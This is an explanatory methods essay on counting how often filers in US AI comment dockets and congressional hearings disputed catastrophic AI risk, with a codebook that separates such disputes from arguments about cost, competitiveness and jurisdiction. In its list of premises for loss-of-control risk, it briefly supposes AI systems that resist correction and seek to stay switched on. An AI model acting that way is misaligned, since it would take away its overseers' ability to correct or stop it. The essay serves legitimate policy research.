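# Public comments and congressional testimony as a record of arguments about AI risk

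## What comment dockets and hearings are, and the question put to them

United States agencies and congressional committees often collect opinions in public before they act. An agency publishes a notice, people and organisations reply in writing, and the agency keeps the replies in a public file called a docket. A committee holds a hearing, where witnesses submit written statements, speak and answer questions. Since 2023, agencies have received thousands of comments and committees have heard many hours of testimony about artificial intelligence (AI) from AI companies, trade associations, universities, advocacy groups and private citizens.

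Some of these authors asked for new rules on AI developers, while others opposed such rules or tried to weaken them. The question is how many of the opponents said that the catastrophic danger was unreal, and how many said something else, for instance that the rules would cost too much, would help China or came from the wrong body.

No published count answers this question. The closest large study, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026), analysed 2,664 comments from 40 federal dockets on AI. It counted the evidence that commenters cited, such as research articles and legal sources, but did not classify their views on risk. Finding an answer therefore means reading the records themselves, which are easy to misread without some knowledge of how they come about.

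### How a comment reaches a docket

The comment procedure developed around binding regulations. Congress often leaves the details of a law to an agency, and the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 sets the default steps for filling them in. The Congressional Research Service, Congress's nonpartisan research staff, describes these steps in *An Overview of Federal Regulations and the Rulemaking Process* (2026). The agency first publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. It then gives "interested persons" a chance to comment, typically for at least 30 days and mostly through the website Regulations.gov. The agency must review the comments and may change its proposal. It then publishes the final rule, along with a statement of the rule's basis and purpose and its responses to the comments.

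A person or organisation that submits a comment is a filer. Filing takes little: the filer types into a web form or attaches a document, and the agency posts the result. Nobody screens filers for expertise. The Administrative Conference of the United States, in *Adoption of Recommendations* (2021), warned agencies that dockets may contain bulk submissions of identical letters, text that software has written, and comments under the names of people who never sent them. (The Conference is a federal body that studies agency procedure.)

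In rulemaking, the text of the Act requires an agency only to consider comments, but courts have long expected it to respond as well. In *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015), the Supreme Court said that an agency must consider and respond to "significant comments". *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments* (Levin 2025) examines the scope of this duty. Under a common formula, a comment is significant if it is relevant and if accepting it would require a change in the rule. Agencies may ignore comments that are obscure, purely speculative or buried in a long advocacy document.

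Courts enforce this duty. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024) the Supreme Court halted a federal air pollution plan because the Environmental Protection Agency had probably failed to give a reasoned reply to one objection. Four dissenting justices said that only one comment in a voluminous file had raised it, and ambiguously at best. Levin cites a 1988 case in which a landfill company lost its right to have a court examine its objections because it had not properly notified the agency of them in time. So a company that expects to sue over a rule has a legal reason to write down every serious objection it has, including the objection that the hazard does not exist.

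An agency can answer a comment without agreeing with it. Tran and colleagues summarise Love's analysis of 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text. Love argues that agencies acknowledge comments partly to build a record that will stand up in court.

### Requests for information

The largest federal consultations on advanced AI were requests for information (RFIs) or requests for comment (RFCs), two names for an agency's call for views that proposes no binding rule. An agency's duty to respond to comments arises when it issues a rule, so that duty does not apply to these requests. The agency may read the comments closely and discuss them at length in a report, but a filer whose argument gets no response has no grounds to sue over the omission.

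An agency also cannot turn the replies directly into law. The *Regulatory Glossary* states that after collecting comments on an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, which is similar to an RFI, an agency must still publish a proposed rule before it can issue a final one. A filer who leaves an objection out of an RFI response can therefore usually raise it later, if the agency proposes a rule.

Filers in a rulemaking benefit from being complete, while those answering an RFI benefit from making the arguments most likely to persuade the officials who asked, on the subject they asked about. A filer with limited space may well drop an argument that it believes but does not need, so the arguments in the record depend a good deal on how each request was worded.

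### Testimony before Congress

Anyone can file a comment, but a committee chooses who testifies at its hearings. The guide to arranging witnesses in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) explains that staff look for candidates, often interview them, and consider which viewpoints the hearing should include. Committees generally try for a range of views, but they are free to invite only witnesses with particular points of view.

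The minority party has some say in choosing witnesses. In the Senate, a majority of a committee's minority members can ask to call their own witnesses on at least one day of the hearing (the Appropriations Committee is exempt). The House has a similar rule, which the Congressional Research Service's *House Committee Hearings* (2025) calls a "backstop": the minority rarely invokes it, because the majority usually agrees to invite the minority's witnesses after some negotiation. The majority still controls the schedule and decides what testimony is pertinent. A tally of what witnesses said therefore partly reflects whom the committees wanted to hear, a weakness that dockets do not share.

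Testimony itself has several parts, and the guide to witness testimony in the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026) sets them out for the Senate:

- The written statement. Witnesses must generally submit it at least a day before they speak, and committees seldom limit its length.
- The oral statement, usually a shortened version of the written one.
- Answers to members. Some committees give each senator five minutes per witness, and staff often draft the questions.
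- Later written answers. Senators often send further questions after the hearing, and witnesses can reply on paper.

The committee may then publish all of this as the hearing record, along with letters and testimony from people who did not appear. House hearings share the main elements, including advance statements and a five-minute rule for questions, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Hearings in the House of Representatives*.

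The written statement and the questioning are different kinds of evidence. Witnesses choose the subject of their written statements, so the arguments there are ones they wanted to make, while members of Congress choose what to ask about in the questioning. A witness may submit ten pages on competition with China without mentioning extinction, then dismiss the risk of extinction in one sentence because a senator asked. Readers who look only at written statements will miss that answer, and those who count it should remember that the senator raised the subject.

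### From the extinction statement to the AI Action Plan

Warnings that AI might destroy humanity are much older than 2023, but May 30 of that year is a convenient starting date for the policy record. That day the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a one-sentence statement calling for the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a priority on the level of pandemics and nuclear war. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it, according to Roose (2023), *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*, in the *New York Times*. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists, and the heads of three leading laboratories, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic. It also notes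 that no leaders from Meta had signed.

The organisers wrote in a preamble that people can find it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and that they hoped to "open up discussion", according to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023). The statement gave opponents of regulation a short, famous claim with well-known signatories to attack. One early reaction was that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already does. Venzke, a policy counsel at the American Civil Liberties Union, recalls this pushback from the organisation's viewpoint in *NTIA’s Balanced Approach* (2024). The objection is about priorities and doesn't require a view on whether the danger is real.

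On October 30, 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. In section 4.6 he directed the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) to consult the public about powerful models whose weights are widely available, and then report back. NTIA is the part of the Commerce Department that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy. Weights are the numbers inside a trained model that determine its output, and a model is called open-weight if anyone can download them. Someone who has the weights can adapt the model to new purposes without training one from scratch, and may also be able to remove its safeguards, as NTIA (2024) explained when it announced the inquiry.

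NTIA published the request, *Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), on February 26, 2024, and allowed 30 days for replies through Regulations.gov. It asked what risks, "if any", come with widely available weights, which are the most severe and most likely, and how they compare with the risks of closed models and other software. Filers who thought the worry baseless could say so in answer to the first question. Filers could also easily use the comparison to argue that release adds little to existing dangers, without judging how large those dangers are. In its report that summer, NTIA advised against restricting open weights for now and recommended that the government build up its capacity to monitor the risks.

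The next consultation came after President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, and three days later signed Executive Order 14179, which called for an AI Action Plan. The National Science Foundation's *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025) went out on February 6 on behalf of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Filers had until March 15 to send up to 15 pages by email or post, and the government promised only to take their comments "into consideration". In April the White House published the replies, which numbered more than 10,000.

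The office wanted ideas for sustaining American "AI dominance" and for keeping "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" off the private sector. Risks appeared as one word in a list of about twenty topics, though filers could raise other topics. In the notice, the administration also said that Biden's order had hampered innovation. Opponents of regulation were therefore writing to officials who already agreed with them, and had little reason to spend any of the 15 pages on whether AI could kill everyone. This was even more true of a later request, the Office of Science and Technology Policy's *Notice of Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), in which the office asked the public in September to identify existing federal statutes and regulations that hinder AI.

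### The danger in question, and the reason for asking

Catastrophic risk means the risk that advanced AI causes mass death, loss of human control or extinction, whether through misuse or its own behaviour. This is wider than the 2023 statement, whose signatories mentioned only extinction and did not say how it would happen. It is much narrower than NTIA's inquiry, which also covered privacy, equity and competition. The definition includes a downloadable model that helps someone build a biological weapon, if mass death could follow, and a system that its operators can no longer control. It excludes biased hiring software, fake intimate images and lost jobs, however serious. A filer who argues that fears of AI disinformation are overblown is therefore not disputing catastrophic risk.

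"Unreal" needs a broad reading as well. Few people write that a catastrophe is impossible, so the question also covers those who call it very unlikely, far off, or without evidence.

The question is worth asking because some groups had a motive to dispute the danger. AI developers, their investors and their trade associations stood to lose money from strict rules, and other groups stood to lose policies they cared about. Any of them with a good case that the danger was unreal had a strong reason to publish it, and a docket gave them an easy, official place to do so. On this reasoning, if opponents wrote thousands of pages but hardly ever disputed the danger, that suggests they had no strong rebuttal.

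If few filers directly dispute the danger, that is some evidence that no good rebuttal existed, but its strength depends on whether filers would have used one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the record would contain few direct disputes 90% of the time if no good rebuttal existed, but only 10% of the time if one did, because filers would nearly always use it. Finding few disputes would then multiply the odds that no good rebuttal existed by nine (0.9 divided by 0.1). But perhaps filers would often withhold a good rebuttal, because an argument about costs is safer and works just as well on the officials concerned. If the record would then contain few disputes 60% of the time even when a good rebuttal existed, the multiplier would drop to 1.5, and the finding would be weak evidence.

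The opposite finding is easier to interpret, because even one careful rebuttal in a docket proves that rebuttals existed, however rare they were. Whether that rebuttal was good is open to argument, and counting filers can't settle it.

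## Choosing the records and the denominator

To measure how often people disputed catastrophic risk, a researcher needs a set of documents to search and a total to divide by. The researcher then counts direct disputes, which are passages arguing that a catastrophic risk is unreal in the broad sense given above.

A few general consultations in which catastrophic risk was at least on topic make a better set than every federal docket on AI. Hardly anyone commenting on AI in medical devices would bring up extinction, so adding such a docket would lower the rate of disputes for reasons unrelated to what people believe. For a broader set, Tran and colleagues searched the Federal Register for eight terms, including "AI" and "frontier model", and got 208 results. They kept the 40 dockets that were strongly related to AI and had led to a government response, such as a report. Requiring a response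 suited their interest in evidence that agencies had engaged with, but it is unnecessary for counting disputes, because filers write before they know whether the agency will respond.

The table lists five of the dockets. Official totals exist for the three largest sources of evidence. NTIA (2023) counted roughly 1,447 comments on AI accountability, NTIA (2024) counted 332 on open weights, and NITRD, the federal office that coordinates computing research, posted 10,068 responses on the AI Action Plan. A dash marks a docket without a confirmed total.

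| Consultation | Agency | Open for comment | Comments | What the agency wanted | Location of files |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI accountability | NTIA | April 13 to June 12, 2023 | about 1,447 | Ways to show that AI systems are trustworthy, such as audits | Regulations.gov, NTIA-2023-0005 |
| Open model weights | NTIA | February 26 to March 27, 2024 | 332 | Risks, benefits and possible regulation of open-weight models | Regulations.gov, NTIA-2023-0009 |
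| AI Action Plan | Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), through NITRD | February 6 to March 15, 2025 | 10,068 | Highest-priority policy actions | NITRD website |
| AI research and development plan | OSTP, through NITRD | April 29 to May 29, 2025 | – | Changes to the 2023 federal research plan | NITRD website |
| Regulatory reform on AI | OSTP | September 26 to October 27, 2025 | – | Rules that hinder AI and should change | Regulations.gov, OSTP-TECH-2025-0067 |

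Three days after the Action Plan deadline, the Federal Register showed a little over 8,700 comments, according to *A look at stakeholder input for the White House AI Action Plan* from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Dividing by that early count instead of the final total would overstate every percentage by about 16%.

### Downloading the files

Regulations.gov holds the two NTIA dockets and the one on regulatory reform. Searching by docket number is safest, though the open-weights docket has 2023 in its number even though NTIA published the notice in 2024. The AI company Imbue used the site's bulk download for *Where are the good policy ideas?*, its analysis of the earlier NTIA docket, from 2023, and has published its own version of the data. Tran and colleagues used the site's API to collect filers' names and affiliations, and filled gaps from the comments themselves.

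The Action Plan responses are on NITRD's website, in a table that gives each document's number, respondent, file name and link. Readers can filter the table by type of respondent. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, used AI to extract 4,784 recommendations from these responses and put them in a searchable database, which it introduced in *What Does America Think the Trump Administration Should Do About AI?* (2025). The database is useful for finding policy proposals but not for finding direct disputes. A sentence calling extinction far-fetched isn't a recommendation and could easily be missing from the database, so the count has to start from the original files.

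Some comments never reach a public website. Tran and colleagues filed freedom-of-information requests for 146 of them.

The dockets also overlap. When the government asked for ideas on its research plan in April 2025, it said it would consider the Action Plan responses again (NITRD, 2025). Many organisations also file repeatedly. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), in its response on regulatory reform, cited its own 2023 response to an earlier OSTP request on national AI priorities. Each docket's rate can include an organisation that also filed elsewhere, but a total across dockets should count each organisation once. That requires matching names. Tran and colleagues, for example, had to treat "Google LLC", "Google Inc." and the subsidiary DeepMind as one organisation.

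### How the wording of a notice affects the count

NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Request for Comment* (2023) asked how developers could prove that their systems are "legal, effective, ethical, safe, and otherwise trustworthy". Its definition of AI was broad enough to include ordinary automated decision systems, and its examples of existing rules included New York City's bias audits for hiring tools. A filer could discuss catastrophe under "safe", but could also write a complete answer about audits without mentioning it. The extinction statement came out only 13 days before comments closed, so many filers had probably already written their comments.

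In NTIA's 2024 notice, by contrast, one of the nine main questions was entirely about risk. The agency asked about new ways states or other groups could use open weights to threaten public health, infrastructure or defence. The notice also defined the models at issue partly by their ability to perform tasks that pose "a serious risk" to security or public safety.

For the Action Plan, the National Science Foundation published a notice with no numbered questions. It encouraged respondents to "suggest concrete AI policy actions".

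A trade association might oppose new rules and privately think that fears of AI-made pandemics are baseless. The 2024 notice asks about the most severe and most likely risks, so an honest answer from the association would dispute the danger directly. The next year's notice asks for proposed actions instead. The association might ask the government to override state AI laws, and the natural reason to give is the cost of complying with fifty sets of rules. It could still dispute the danger, but it would have to raise the subject itself. If it doesn't, its opinion appears only in the 2024 docket, even though it held the same opinion in both years.

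This mechanism is plausible, but nobody has measured the size of its effect. The administration, the technology and the people who filed all changed between 2024 and 2025. *Lost in Translation* (2025), a study of AI consultations in three countries, also found that the mix of respondents varied with outreach and consultation design. The best available check would be to compare filings from organisations that filed in both years, which would hold the filer constant but not the political climate.

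Despite the 2025 wording, some responses still addressed risk. IFP classed 605 of the 4,784 recommendations as being about evidence of risks. These proposed ways to learn about risks, such as testing or incident reports, and they covered AI risks of every kind.

Responses to the 2024 notice are also easier to code. NTIA asked filers to number their answers to match the questions, so a coder can often tell whether someone answered the question on risk without mentioning catastrophe or skipped it. Skipping was common, according to Aaronson (2025), whose *Talking to a Brick Wall* counted 52 questions and sub-questions in the notice and found that most people concentrated on one or two.

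### What to remove before counting

Removing exact duplicates is the least controversial step. Imbue found 1,476 listed documents in the 2023 docket, and about 1,450 after setting aside duplicates, throwaway comments and deleted entries. Aaronson found 326 distinct comments in the 2024 docket, six fewer than the official count. NITRD removed duplicates and "non-responsive" submissions before posting the Action Plan files, so its figure of 10,068 is a cleaned total, unlike NTIA's 1,447 and 332.

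Mass campaigns are harder to detect because participants often personalise a template. Tran and colleagues show two nearly identical letters about AI and copyright, one from an artist in the animation industry and the other from a small-business owner. To find such letters, they computed a similarity score for every pair of comments in a docket. Identical texts score 1, and the score falls with the number of characters that must be inserted or deleted to turn one text into the other, relative to their combined length. They treated pairs scoring above 0.90 as near-duplicates and checked all 47 by hand.

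They removed campaign letters partly because earlier research had found that such letters have little measurable influence on final rules, but influence is irrelevant when the question is what people argued. If 500 people sent the same letter calling AI catastrophe a myth, deleting every copy would hide the argument, while counting all 500 would treat one author's text as 500 separate ones. A sensible compromise is to keep one copy and record how many people sent it.

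Length limits remove far more comments. Tran and colleagues dropped PDF comments shorter than two pages, which accounted for most of the reduction from 13,698 comments to 2,664. At least 8,327 of the excluded comments came from individuals. This makes sense for a study of citations, since people seldom cite sources in a paragraph. But a comment can dispute AI risk directly in very few words. "The idea that AI will wipe out humanity is science fiction" (an invented comment) is under 60 characters, so it would fail even the 75-character minimum in Imbue's *Methodology for analyzing the individual comments to the NTIA’s AI RFC*.

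Imbue started with 1,262 comments from individuals. It excluded 3 that were not in English, 14 duplicates, 2 that consisted only of images, 30 that were too short and 15 that were longer than 20,000 characters, which left 1,198. It based the upper limit on what its language models and human readers could handle. That limit would be a mistake in a study of arguments about AI risk, because one would expect to find careful rebuttals in documents of that length. Imbue read the excluded comments by hand to check that leaving them out made no substantial difference, and any study that sets length limits should do the same.

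Coders need a separate rule for attachments. Many filers type "see attached" into the web form and put their whole argument in a PDF, so a coder who reads only the form will miss it. Imbue added the text of every attachment to the comment. Tran and colleagues reviewed 165 submissions with multiple attachments, found that those after the first were mostly copies in another format or supporting material such as research papers and news articles, and kept only the first. Their rule is better for counting disputes, but it needs one addition. If a filer attaches someone else's article denying the danger, the coder should not count it as the filer's own argument but should note it, especially if the filer endorses it in the covering letter.

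Many comments from individuals are anonymous. Aaronson counted 81 in the 2024 docket, about a third of all those from individuals. For the Action Plan, the government required respondents to give a name, yet IFP found that around 40% of individual submissions were anonymous or under an obvious pseudonym. There is little reason to exclude anonymous comments from a count of what individuals wrote, since they still make arguments. They are useless for studying motives, though, because nobody can tell whether the author works for an AI company or whether one person filed five times.

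### Counting organisations and individuals apart

Individuals filed most of the comments in all three large dockets, but their share varied. Imbue counted 1,262 individuals and 186 organisations in the 2023 docket. The organisations were 52 corporations, 31 industry groups, 76 non-profits and 27 academic groups. A congressman and the Senate Judiciary Committee also filed. Some organisations filed under an employee's name, and Imbue tried to reclassify those comments. Aaronson classed 241 of the 326 comments in the 2024 docket as coming from individuals, and IFP put the number at 9,313 of 10,068 for the 2025 docket.

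IFP found that around 95% of those 9,313 individual submissions related to AI and copyright, and that over 90% were extremely short and had little substance. A rate calculated over the whole docket therefore mainly reflects how many artists and other members of the public wrote about copyright.

Pooling the two groups can also create a false trend. Suppose, with invented rates, that 4% of organisations and 0.1% of individuals dispute catastrophic risk in every docket. Organisations and other non-individual filers made up about 26% of the 2024 comments but only 7.5% of those in 2025. The pooled rate would then fall from 1.1% to 0.4%, and someone might conclude that people had become less willing to dispute the risk, although neither group had changed.

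Counts of the organisations in the 2025 docket differ. IFP identified 721 organisational submissions that it thought most likely to contain substantive ideas. IAPP's *AI in every home* gives about 755, which is also the result of subtracting IFP's count of individuals from the total. The difference of 34 is too small to affect any conclusion about rates.

### One count, three rates

The Action Plan docket contains 10,068 submissions, 721 of them from organisations. As an invented example, suppose coders find that 100 submissions mention catastrophic risk in any way, and that 30 of these, all from organisations, are direct disputes. The 30 disputes would be 0.3% of all submissions, 4.2% of organisational submissions and 30% of the submissions that mention catastrophic risk.

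The 0.3% is a share of the documents that officials received. It is the chance that an official who opened one at random would find a direct dispute.

The right figure for how often organisations chose to dispute the danger is 4.2%. It comes closest to answering the question about opponents of regulation, but its denominator still includes organisations that support regulation and others that wrote only about topics such as electricity supply. If coders also record who opposed new rules, they can divide by the number of opponents instead. If there were 300 opponents (another invented number) and all 30 disputes came from them, the rate would be 10%.

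The 30% is the share of those who brought the subject up who rejected the danger, rather than accepting it or leaving the matter open. It is also the most easily distorted of these figures, because it depends on what counts as a mention. In its Action Plan response, the group AI 2030 (2025) asked itself about the most critical "challenges and risks" of AI, then listed problems such as scarce training data, economic barriers and workforce preparedness. A search for the word "risk" would pick this up, although none of those is a catastrophic risk. If such loose coding raised the number of mentions from 100 to 200, the 30% would drop to 15%, while the 0.3% and the 4.2% would stay the same.

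Researchers should report all three rates and the raw count. Otherwise, a writer could use correctly calculated figures selectively, quoting only the 30% rate to make denial look widespread or only the 0.3% rate to make it look almost nonexistent.

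## Telling a dispute about risk from an argument about cost, competition or jurisdiction

The claim that licensing would ruin small AI companies is an argument about cost. A filer who makes it may think talk of extinction is nonsense, or may fear extinction and consider licensing a poor remedy. Counting direct disputes about risk therefore requires a codebook, a set of written rules for labelling passages that is clear enough that a second reader, working alone, would usually pick the same labels.

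Climate researchers have built codebooks for a similar problem. Coan, Boussalis and colleagues (2021), in *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, sorted claims from conservative think tanks and blogs into five categories: warming isn't happening, humans aren't causing it, its effects won't be bad, solutions won't work, and climate science or scientists are unreliable. Coan, Malla and colleagues (2026), in *Large language model reveals an increase in climate contrarian speech*, revised the list and applied it to three decades of speeches in Congress. Because they used separate labels instead of a single one for "opposes climate action", they could see that complaints about the cost of climate policy made up about a third of all contrarian claims and that attacks on the science were much rarer.

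They also found that the older list mixed claims that are contrarian in themselves with claims that contrarians often make. Contrarians often say that carbon capture is unproven, but so do many people who accept mainstream climate science. The same problem can arise with comments on AI rules. Opponents of the rules often praise open-source software, and someone classifying their comments may, after reading a few hundred, start to mistake that praise for a denial of danger.

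### The codes

*Team Based Qualitative Analysis-Macqueen*, a reader's notes on a guide by MacQueen and colleagues, lists six parts of a good codebook entry: the code, a brief definition, a full definition, when to use the code, when not to use it, and examples. The table gives a shortened entry for each code, with invented examples.

| Code | Use it when the filer | Do not use it when the filer | Specimen |
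|---|---|---|---|
| Direct dispute: unreal | says the catastrophe cannot happen or makes no sense | says only that it is improbable | "Software has no desires, so it cannot turn on us." |
| Direct dispute: unlikely | allows that it could happen but calls the chance very small | thinks the chance is small only if the government acts | "An asteroid is more likely to finish us off than AI." |
| Direct dispute: distant | puts the danger far in the future | says only that today's models are harmless | "Machines that could threaten humanity are fifty years away." |
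| Direct dispute: unsupported | says evidence for the danger is missing or weak | says only that rules should rest on evidence | "No study has shown that AI could cause mass death." |
| Marginal risk | says an act adds little to dangers that exist without it | only asks for research on the added danger | "Any recipe in this model is also in the library." |
| Cost | says a rule would burden firms, research or users, or favour big firms over small ones | objects only that foreign rivals would gain | "Yearly audits would bankrupt start-ups." |
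| Competitiveness | says a rule would weaken the United States or its firms against foreign rivals | is worried about competition between American firms | "Licensing would hand the lead to China." |
| Jurisdiction | says the wrong body is acting or lacks the legal power | accepts the body's power but dislikes its plan | "Only Congress can create a licensing system." |
| Displacement | says attention to catastrophe draws attention away from present harms | lists present harms without making that comparison | "While officials debate extinction, biased software is rejecting tenants." |
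| Acceptance | treats a catastrophic risk as real and serious | accepts only smaller harms, such as fraud | "AI could help terrorists start a pandemic." |
| Other objection | opposes a rule for a reason not listed above | gives no reason | "Criminals would ignore the ban." |
| Neutral mention | brings up catastrophic risk without taking a view | takes a view anywhere in the submission | "Some scientists have warned of extinction." |
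| Silence | never mentions catastrophic risk | mentions it even once | "Stop AI companies from training on my drawings." (the whole comment) |

Coders should also record whether the filer supports or opposes new rules, since "we oppose licensing" is a position without an argument and gets no code from the table. They should also record which catastrophe the filer means. Some filers take the threat of terrorists with AI-designed viruses seriously but dismiss the idea of AI taking over, so a single submission can contain both an acceptance and a direct dispute.

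### Checking the list for gaps

In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues rewrote three arguments from the popular press as numbered premises and conclusions. The coding table should have a place for each argument, whether or not it succeeds.

The Distraction Argument is that talk of existential risk diverts attention from present harms. The displacement code covers the same argument. The Argument from Human Frailty is that serious danger comes from human recklessness, ignorance or malice, so takeover scenarios deserve few extra resources. Filers who use it often accept that misuse is a risk but play down loss of control, which is why the coding should record which catastrophe they mean.

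The Checkpoints for Intervention Argument is harder to classify. Its premise is that people would have several chances to stop a dangerous AI, such as not building it, keeping it away from weapons or switching it off. A filer who expects people to use these chances without any new rules is calling the catastrophe unlikely, but one who wants the government to make sure they do accepts that the risk is real. Swoboda and colleagues note that the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in AI development, whose signatories did not dismiss the danger, can be read as an application of the same idea.

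*Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) has a much longer list, with 38 lines of optimistic reasoning about existential risk. The list is based on arguments about AI that language models extracted from the Lex Fridman podcast. Many fit one of the four direct disputes, but some don't. Five speakers argued that AI is more likely to save humanity from threats such as nuclear weapons and engineered diseases than to destroy it. Someone could believe this and still think AI is very dangerous, so this argument goes under "other objection".

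Attacks on motives go there too. The climate codebook in *Modeling Discourse Profiles in Climate Misinformation Discourse* (2026) has a separate category for claims that scientists and activists are alarmist, corrupt or politically motivated. The AI equivalent is the charge that large companies exaggerate the danger to win rules that only they can afford to follow. This charge casts doubt on the people giving the warning but leaves open whether they are right. If coders find it often, it should get its own code.

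### Several codes and one main code

Most submissions, and many single paragraphs, contain more than one argument. *Detecting Statements in Text* (2024), which reworked the earlier climate data, allowed several labels per paragraph for this reason. A comment should likewise receive every code that applies.

The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, said in a one-sentence summary of its comment on open weights that restrictions would be ineffective against risk, slow innovation, reduce competition and make the United States less competitive. The sentence needs three codes, because ineffectiveness counts as an "other objection", slower innovation and reduced competition both count as cost, and the claim about the United States counts as competitiveness. The Center did not deny in the summary that AI is dangerous.

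Each submission also gets one main code, for the argument its request depends on most. A coder can find it by removing each argument in turn and judging which removal would weaken the request most. If two arguments seem equally important, the coder uses the longer one. Based on its summary, the Center for Data Innovation's submission would get cost as its main code.

The main code records a submission's main argument, so that a passing remark isn't mistaken for a strategy. Suppose a trade association writes twelve pages on compliance costs and one sentence calling extinction a fantasy. The comment counts as containing a direct dispute, but its main code is cost. A study should report how many submissions contain a direct dispute and how many have one as their main argument, because the first number could be several times the second.

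### How far a dispute goes

Direct disputes range from a sneer to a detailed reply, so each one also gets a grade.

- Grade 1 is a dismissive word or a bare assertion, such as "science fiction".
- Grade 2 is a claim with a reason, such as "AI won't seek power, because evolution didn't shape it".
- Grade 3 is an answer to a named premise of the opposing case. The filer states a step in the argument for catastrophe and explains why it fails.

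IBM provides an example of grade 1. According to a colleague's account in Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say*, IBM executive Christina Montgomery told a Senate briefing that she didn't think AI was an existential risk and that the country didn't need licensing. In that account, she gave no reason for either view. If she gave one at the briefing, the grade should be higher, which is a good reason to code original statements instead of news reports.

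Coders need a list of premises to recognise grade 3. Swoboda and colleagues' summary of the case for extinction risk supplies one. On loss of control, the premises are roughly these:

- People cannot specify exactly what they want an AI to do.
- An AI with almost any goal would benefit from staying switched on and acquiring resources.
- Its abilities could overtake human abilities quickly.
- It would resist attempts to correct it.
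- Once it was far more intelligent than people, they could not regain control.

On misuse, the main premise is that AI makes weapons of mass destruction easier to build and puts the necessary expertise in more hands.

The podcast study shows the difference between grades 2 and 3. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that catastrophic risks are overstated. One of his reasons, that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs, would be grade 2. His response to a specific threat, AI systems that manipulate people, would be grade 3. He said that everyone will have an AI assistant at least as smart as the attacker, and that it will block manipulative messages like a spam filter.

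On the same podcast, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argued that existential risks allow no second chance. This conflicts with LeCun's point about countermeasures, since a countermeasure that arrives after extinction is useless. A filer would still have to raise the problem of irreversibility and answer it to get grade 3 on this point, because a conflict between two people's views does not count as a reply.

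The grade matters more than the count for judging whether careful rebuttals exist. One docket might have 200 filers who call extinction "science fiction" without saying why. Another might have only two filers who dispute the risk directly, one of whom goes through the argument for loss of control and explains where it fails. Only the second docket contains a careful rebuttal. The count is still the right measure of how common open disbelief was.

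A grade describes what a filer attempted, so a grade 3 answer can still be wrong. Grade 3 answers may also be rare for a reason unrelated to the strength of the case. Swoboda and colleagues found hardly any scholarly work that systematically argues against existential risk from AI. One of the researchers works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the pause letter, so a sceptic might want to check their search. If they are right, filers had little published work to borrow from and would have had to write careful rebuttals themselves.

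### When a filer calls the danger speculative

Stout (2024), in *Comments of the International Center for Law & Economics*, told NTIA that the supposed risks of AI "remain largely hypothetical" and compared proposals to regulate them to shadowboxing. He also wanted "a solid evidentiary basis as a threshold for intervention". The first claim is about the danger, while the second, though easily confused with it, is about how much proof a regulator should have before acting.

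To distinguish a dispute about risk from the other arguments, a coder can remove the policy recommendation and check whether any claim about the danger remains. Nothing remains of Stout's demand for evidence, but his remark that the risks are hypothetical is still a claim about the danger, and it fits the "unsupported" code. He was writing about AI risks in general, so he may not have meant catastrophic misuse. But in the same section he discusses chatbots that might reveal how to build advanced weapons, and says developers would have every incentive to fix the problem, so catastrophic misuse seems to be among the risks he meant. The best code is probably a direct dispute at grade 2, with a note that it is borderline.

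The test also works on two statements about SB 1047, a California bill on advanced AI, quoted in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). Members of Congress from California disputed the danger, writing that there was "little scientific evidence" that advanced models would cause mass casualties. Governor Gavin Newsom, in the quoted part of his veto message, only set a standard for policy, saying that the state's approach must rest on "empirical evidence and science".

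Climate researchers faced the same difficulty with the sentence "climate models are uncertain". Coan and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that the sentence is true, and becomes contrarian only when someone uses it to reject climate science or the need for action.

A coder has only the text and cannot tell whether a demand for proof is a polite form of denial. Casper and colleagues describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries called for more research to delay regulation. Some AI companies may well be doing the same, but Casper and colleagues warn against jumping to conclusions from quotes out of context. They also argue that a lack of evidence can be a reason to regulate, for instance by requiring companies to disclose what they know. Someone can therefore agree that the evidence is thin and still want rules, so studies should report the "unsupported" disputes separately from claims that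 catastrophe is unreal or unlikely.

### When a filer wants to regulate uses, not models

A common proposal is to punish people who misuse AI rather than regulate the models. Chilson and Whitehair (2024) argued for this on behalf of the Abundance Institute, a non-profit that promotes new technology, in *Public Interest Comment on the National Telecommunications and Information Administration*. They compared AI models to electricity, writing that governments regulate power generation, but not to stop people from burning their houses down with bad home repairs.

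Their proposal depends on their claim that all the risks in NTIA's notice would come from the use of a model. Someone who fears that an AI could escape human control during training or testing, before anyone has put it to use, would disagree with them. They also favour penalties after harm, which work for fraud but not for a disaster with no survivors to collect damages.

Still, coding this as a direct dispute would be a mistake. A person could fear a catastrophe and prefer rules on use because rules on models seem unworkable. Unstated premises are also common. Koçak and colleagues found that 76% of the conclusions in their podcast data relied on at least one premise the speaker left out. Coders who treated every such premise as a dispute would be supplying much of the filers' argument themselves.

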